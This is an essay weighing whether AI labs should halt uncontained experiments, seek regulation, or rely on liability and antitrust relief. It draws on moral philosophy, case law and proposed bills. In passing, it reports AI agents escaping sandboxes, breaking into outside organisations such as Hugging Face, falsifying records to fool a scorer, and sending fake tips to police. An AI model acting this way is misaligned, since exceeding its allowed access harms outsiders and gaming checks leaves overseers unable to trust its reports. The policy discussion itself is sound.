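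In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. At first each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl. Later the bandits become uneasy, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm still counts as a share. On this view, a lab cannot excuse a dangerous test by saying that one more run hardly adds to the total.

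The excuse that someone else will do it needs a different reply, because if rivals would carry on, the lab's choice may make no difference. Glover considered a principle he took from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them enter through him. Applied to AI, the principle would require a lab to stop imposing the risk whatever its rivals do. Glover was wary of it because he suspected that a person who refuses when the victims fare no better may care mainly about staying blameless.

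Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, replied the following year that people can refuse to do something because of what it does to others, without thinking about their own virtue. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers another reply, using a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but they killed him together and both acted wrongly. By the same reasoning, a lab that runs uncontained tests could not excuse itself by saying that other labs run them too.

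But unlike either of Parfit's gunmen, a lab can claim that outsiders would be worse off if it stopped, because more dangerous developers would take over the work. This is a good answer if it is true, because the duty to stop exists to protect outsiders, and it would be strange for that duty to put them in greater danger. If they understood the choice, they would have reason to want the lab to continue.

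The lab should have to show that *dr* is above 1 for the experiment, because the lab is imposing the risk. It could not do so for most uncontained tests, since hardly any of the work would move to rivals. The people at risk today may also differ from those who would gain. Hugging Face, for example, got nothing from OpenAI's lead that would have made up for the break-in.

American courts have long refused to excuse a company's carelessness because its competitors are careless too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand held the owners of the two tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

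### Whether a visible stop would move anyone

So far the calculation has left out how rivals and governments might react to a stop. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a published report finding the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

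Public distrust of the labs strengthens the case for a lab stopping alone. According to Olson, critics such as Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley suspect that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs would preserve their lead. This suspicion hardly applies to a lab that stops alone, because it gives up some of its lead.

Karnofsky expects a stop by one developer alone to fail. He describes a wide "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but nobody can show that they are dangerous, and he thinks that stopping there would look like crying wolf. Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, when it tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

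He does allow that a unilateral pause to "sound the alarm" could someday be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics. He wrote that in February, before anyone knew of the year's escapes. A lab that stops after a containment failure can point to the failure itself and to the companies its agents broke into, so it is less likely to seem to be raising a false alarm.

There is some evidence that a lab's example can spread. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on those frameworks. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In September Anthropic committed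 on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry.

However, these measures are a much smaller sacrifice than a halt. It is also hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's example in September from that of the Hugging Face breach, which had given the government its own reasons to act.

OpenAI's halts are a closer test, with mixed results. The first began in July, and by mid-September four leading American labs had endorsed a slowdown. But they were reacting to the breach and to rapid progress at least as much as to OpenAI's partial halt. No rival appears to have suspended its own tests because OpenAI had. Anthropic later delayed its next model by six weeks, but Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of his proposals for legislation. More than a month after OpenAI's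 first halt, Bessent was still saying that America could not pause.

Other researchers did follow the geneticists who halted work in 1974, but those geneticists had few commercial rivals. On this evidence, a lab should not count on rivals copying its halt. It would improve the odds by publishing what failed, what work it had stopped and what would let it restart, because rivals could then copy a specific measure and governments could use it as a draft rule.

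### Investors, computing bills and directors' duties

A stop can be expensive even if it works. When the labs endorsed slower development in September, world markets dipped on the next trading day. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Olson reports that it was expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Karpf notes that it was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A long halt would have made those numbers hard to justify.

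Labs also commit to computing capacity years ahead, and they generally owe the money whether or not they use the chips. Suppose a lab idled a fifth of a one-gigawatt data centre for 33 days, the longest OpenAI's September pause could have lasted. At the rents Huang quoted to Klein, it would waste roughly $700 million to $900 million. The fifth is invented, and a sensible lab would lose less by using the chips to serve customers or run isolated tests. The delay to its next model would probably cost more than the idle chips.

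These costs can bias a decision long before anyone makes it. A company that has promised investors rapid growth has a reason to classify a recurring failure as an isolated lapse, just as Anthropic had a reason under its old policy to conclude that its models were still below the threshold.

The law gives directors more freedom than this pressure suggests. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess decisions made in good faith, with proper information and without a conflict of interest. A board could easily defend a temporary halt as a way to avoid lawsuits, regulation and lost customer trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other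 people the company affects and the company's stated public purpose.

Directors may be in more legal danger if they ignore a safety problem than if they stop work. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Two years later, another Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A board that knew its lab's repairs had failed and did nothing could face a similar claim, at least if the next escape seriously damaged the company. Directors' duties are therefore a poor excuse for refusing to stop, although shareholders can still punish a board by selling their shares or voting it out.

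### Antitrust law and the request for an exemption

Stopping together would relieve most of the competitive pressure, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Some kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, so courts do not consider their benefits. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a court might treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output. Section 1 does not apply to a company that stops on its own, because it has made no agreement.

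Safety has not been a reliable defence for such agreements. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that a company cannot defend an agreement under the rule of reason by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

The legal risk depends on how the labs design a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that resembles the restart rules of other industries. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. According to Lawfare's analysis, the antitrust risk varies with how much commitment the scheme requires. Letting each lab decide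 for itself should carry less legal risk than a binding contract, but it gives each lab less assurance that the others will stop.

The labs worried about antitrust law before their difficulties in 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside the companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what the law allows.

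An antitrust suit by four consumers over the labs' calls for a slowdown has made those worries concrete. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on something, and public praise for the same idea from four chief executives is not necessarily an agreement. But a company's lawyers will probably tell it to say less to its rivals about pausing while the case continues.

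AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration is accusing the companies of seeking protection from competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

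The labs may not need anything so broad. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Another Lawfare piece proposes that antitrust agencies could promise, in published guidance, to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or that Congress could create an exemption like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Such guidance would protect joint research more clearly than it would protect an agreement to stop selling or developing something.

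Huang scorns any request for relief from antitrust or product liability law. He told Klein that companies asking for regulation should not ask to be excused from existing regulations, as 箫雨 (2026) reports in *黄仁勋再对AI公司放话*. He is right that a lab can slow down alone without either kind of relief. But a company can, without contradiction, ask for a new safety rule and an exception to an old competition rule that obstructs the new one, as the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks shows.

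Huang also conflates the help with antitrust that Amodei asked for in his September essay with relief from liability. Bessent and other officials say AI companies want that relief, but have not named the companies. The request for liability relief deserves Huang's scorn much more. An antitrust exemption could at least help labs to stop together, whereas a lab that did not have to pay for the damage its escaped agents caused would have one less reason to contain them.

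## Whether a developer can stop and seek regulation too

A lab that is waiting for Congress to decide on an antitrust exemption can stop its own uncontained tests in the meantime. The words "rather than" suggest a choice between stopping work and seeking regulation, but a stop governs what one developer does, while regulation governs what all of them must do. A developer can therefore combine them in four ways:

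- Stop and seek rules. The geneticists of 1974 did this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends something similar on a larger scale. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China over an international slowdown.
- Stop without seeking rules. Sacks dared the labs to do this, and Huang's advice at the summit amounts to the same thing, since he thinks existing law is sufficient.
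- Continue and seek rules. Amodei defends this for AI development as a whole. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote.
- Continue without seeking rules. President Trump comes closest to this view. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), he has shunned new AI regulation. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but nobody in this dispute defends it for a lab that admits it cannot contain its experiments.

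A lab can also stop some of its work without stopping all of it. On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. By the end of that week it had announced its pause in tool-using work. For about a month, OpenAI kept that work paused and sought rules while the rest of its business continued.

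### What the labs ask for

Amodei's November essay has the most detailed proposals. He would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block internal training as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a well-defined administrative process. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

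A risk assessment protects outsiders only if somebody tests its assumptions. One might have helped in July, because a competent assessor would have asked whether anybody had switched on the monitoring. But OpenAI wrote a safety case for its September run, and the model still got out.

Compulsory disclosure might have prevented more. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's announcement in July. If OpenAI had announced in late May that its agents had reached the internet from a closed sandbox, other labs might have checked their own test machines weeks earlier. But a May announcement would have been too late to prevent Anthropic's April break-ins, and OpenAI's security staff did not understand by then what had happened. At a guess, an embedded evaluator might have noticed what one team had seen and the others had missed.

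After the Hugging Face breach, an official with the power to block training could have refused to let OpenAI restart its largest training run on 28 August without better evidence. The official could also have held back similar research runs, including the one that escaped in September. To do so, the official would have had to spot a weakness that OpenAI had missed in its own repairs. Lifland expects any such system to involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

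The waiting period would not have prevented any of the escapes, because it restricts what a lab may do with a finished model's help, and the escapes happened while labs were training and testing models. It is meant for a different danger, that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, though he calls the estimate highly uncertain.

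### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman's proposal is about more distant dangers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

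Without a threshold, nobody can say whether the July models would have crossed it. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, is also a poor fit for containment. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

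Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers can use it to compare models on the same text if they allow for differences in how the models divide up words. But it doesn't reflect how many copies of a model work together, as the July agents did. Reinforcement learning can also make an agent much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity would need a second limit alongside it, based on what the agents can do together and what they can reach.

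### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had already written a request for regulation as a draft bill. In October Politico obtained the confidential draft, which the company had been showing to members of Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

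Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why blocking a model would be hard even above those thresholds. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

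In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Brian Merchant (2026), a journalist who writes critically about the technology industry, concludes that the government could not have used this bill to intervene in any of the summer's incidents. These include the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model sent fake tips to the Philadelphia police. He is probably right about the result, but he judges the incidents by the damage they did, while the draft's test is the risk a model poses. A nearly harmless escape could reveal a model capable of far worse. Even then, the department would struggle to prove in court that harm on that scale was imminent.

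The draft limits when the government may block a model, but that does not make it lawful to kill people with one. Merchant therefore goes too far in also describing the draft as legal permission for AI models to put dozens of lives at risk, and in quoting a joke that Anthropic could kill 49 people before anyone could legally stop it. The draft would also change more than "precisely nothing", since Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures.

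Still, both thresholds are far too high for the experiments at issue here. A test that might shut down a hospital network for a week would probably fall below them, and a developer should not be free to impose that risk on outsiders just because the bill would not let officials intervene.

The draft was also weaker than what Amodei asked for six weeks later. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, whereas he now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The draft let evaluators certify themselves, but his essay calls for evaluators to be government agencies or organisations they license. Between the draft and the essay, Anthropic promised to revise the bill after a backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The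 company may have changed its mind, or its chief executive may ask for more in public than its lobbyists do in private, and the next draft should help to show which.

### Two opposite charges of regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. When a government keeps out newcomers or holds back substitutes, a few firms gain a great deal, while each customer loses too little to fight over it. Some of his evidence came from weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers used many trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

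Sacks applies this to Amodei's essay, arguing that only big labs could afford the proposed rules. Merchant also calls Anthropic's plan regulatory capture, but he objects that the draft bill would require very little of the company. Both could be right, since they are discussing different documents, but tightening the bill to satisfy Merchant would strengthen Sacks's complaint.

To illustrate Sacks's point about fixed costs, suppose that compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small firms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models, so a business that adapts a small model for its own use has nothing to pay.

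An exemption also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. For containment, it might be better to base the rule on the experiment and cover anyone who tests an agent above a certain level of hacking ability, whatever the company's size. Most startups run no such tests, and a startup that does can endanger outsiders as much as Anthropic can.

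The labs can also answer the charge of capture by proposing rules that would restrain them. The blocking power Amodei proposes could stop Anthropic's own training, which would be an odd thing to seek if the company only wanted protection from rivals. The draft bill would restrain the labs much less. In June the government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, but under the draft it would have needed a court's agreement to block them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. Wanting protection from arbitrary orders is understandable, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold for blocking a model so high.

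Merchant objects to who wrote the bill as well as to its content. He thinks companies should not write the laws that govern them, and that a weak bill can use up the political will for a strong one. Legislators do need technical knowledge that the labs have, and other people can correct a bad draft, but the critics of this one could do so only because somebody leaked it. A company that wants its draft to count as a contribution to public debate should publish it.

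### Rules take longer than tests

Amodei has acknowledged that delay is a problem. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. California's SB 53 was quicker, taking about a year from introduction to entry into force. By comparison, OpenAI halted its riskiest work within days in late September.

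Rules take a long time to pass, so a lab has good reason to stop a dangerous test without waiting for them. It should still ask for rules, since they will take even longer if nobody asks. But a request can also cause delay if it comes with a promise to override state laws, because Congress might remove existing protections years before it agrees on adequate replacements.

### The law in force and on the way

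Huang told Klein that there are already plenty of laws. Some laws written for AI do apply to the labs' experiments, but most would give officials information about an escape and little power to prevent another.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it offers after an escape in testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce it against general-purpose models | Incident reports, fines and limits on sale in Europe |
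| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical incidents, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House of Representatives in July | Assessments by evaluators who must meet standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | A court order, if harm above the thresholds is imminent |

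The European law has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in question.

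That defence looks weaker for the Hugging Face breach than for some other incidents, because customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part. The act also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce large-scale risks from development, as well as from sale and use. But the research model that led the attack was never on the market. If the exemption covers such models, the law is weakest for the models that most need containment.

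California's SB 53 uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, 50 people or $1 billion, to define the catastrophic risks that a large developer must plan for and assess, including those from its internal use of models. Unlike the draft, it does not use them to limit when officials may step in, because it gives officials no power to halt a test. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified records to fool a scorer, so OpenAI might have had to report them, but its lawyers could have argued either way.

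The accord is newer and vaguer than the older laws. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards include conditions for stopping a test, the accord could do more for containment than the laws. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it mainly risks embarrassment.

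Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft because the Act includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Both pending bills would override state laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Anthropic's draft has better provisions on containment failures, so Congress could sensibly adopt those and drop the rest of the draft.

### Liability as a third course

Huang, who warned the labs about civil and criminal liability, trusts the courts more than new rules. Liability gives a lab a reason to be careful, and it does not require the labs to consent or anyone in government to know how a sandbox works.

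American law may cover less than Huang assumes. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Merchant is right that some of the summer's acts would be felonies if a person had committed them, but OpenAI's staff did not intend to break into Hugging Face, and an agent cannot stand trial. Prosecutors would have a better case if a lab ignored repeated escapes and somebody died, because causing a death through gross negligence can be manslaughter.

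A victim could more easily sue for negligence, by showing that the lab failed to take reasonable care. But many American courts do not let people recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly financial. Hugging Face also now belongs to Nvidia, which might hesitate to sue one of its largest customers.

Courts could go further and apply strict liability, as they do to blasting with explosives. A company that blasts pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution, because it chose to expose its neighbours to an unusual danger. Strict liability would suit tests of an agent's hacking ability, which expose outsiders to a danger they have not accepted. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei proposes a milder rule, under which companies that fail to take reasonable care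 pay in proportion to their fault. He also says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This answers part of Huang's complaint about special treatment, since Amodei is asking for regulation in addition to liability.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when each tool works better. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator could, and it saves money because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims might never sue.

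All of these conditions apply to the labs. They know far more about their models than any official does, which supports Huang's position. But suppose that a series of tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. A lab worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would save money by not spending $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the public would gain more from the precaution than it cost. If there is only an even chance that victims will trace the damage to the lab, its expected loss falls to $500 million. These figures are invented, but the problem of tracing is real, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Compulsory insurance would help with some large losses, but no insurer could cover the worst ones.

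Mowshowitz also concludes that liability is vital but not enough on its own. It mostly applies after harm, when an escape may already have done damage that money cannot repair. A court can order a company to stop an activity that threatens serious harm, but the person asking usually has to show that the harm is likely, which is difficult before an escape and much easier after a second one. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would have prevented state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which would have weakened this safeguard.

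Huang has also suggested a private sanction. In October he said that Nvidia would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI, though he limited the promise and still preferred to accelerate (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*). A supplier can act before any harm occurs, and a lab cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia would lose the sale, and nobody elected it to judge which labs are safe.

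### Whether the labs are inconsistent

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

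Signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so it is hard to tell from their number why people distrust Anthropic. The charge still deserves an answer, because critics can reasonably ask whether a company that continues work it calls dangerous believes what it says.

Amodei can call for regulation and still defend Anthropic's continued development, just as a fisherman can ask for a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing, because the stock will collapse whether or not he stops. The argument for a law would be just as good even if Amodei were a hypocrite. But calling for regulation does not excuse running an uncontained test, because halting it protects outsiders immediately and rivals would take over hardly any of the work. Similarly, a fisherman who used dynamite beside a public beach could not excuse himself by asking for a ban on dynamite,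 since swimmers would be safer as soon as he stopped, whatever the other boats did.

If a developer asks for regulation while continuing AI development in general, that therefore reflects badly at most on the developer, not on its argument. The argument itself is flawed if the developer uses its request for regulation to justify running a test it cannot contain. The November statement, which is mostly about the race to build self-improving AI, is fair evidence about how far to trust Anthropic, but it does not show that the laws Anthropic wants would be bad.

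Trust still matters because outsiders have to take the labs' word for many things, including how much a stop would harm them. Anthropic's recent conduct is mixed evidence. It has let in embedded evaluators, which it wants the law to require of every developer. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring. But while Amodei recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic is trying only 14. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead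 of 50.

Amodei calls the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Both men may be right, since the delay could set Anthropic back a lot while giving everyone else very little extra time. Lifland's figures suggest that keeping up even the 14-day wait would achieve more.

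OpenAI has a somewhat better claim to have acted on its own warnings. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". ABC News quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Although OpenAI paused only after a second containment failure and chose its own terms for restarting, it did not wait for the rules it was asking for before acting on the agents it had failed to contain.
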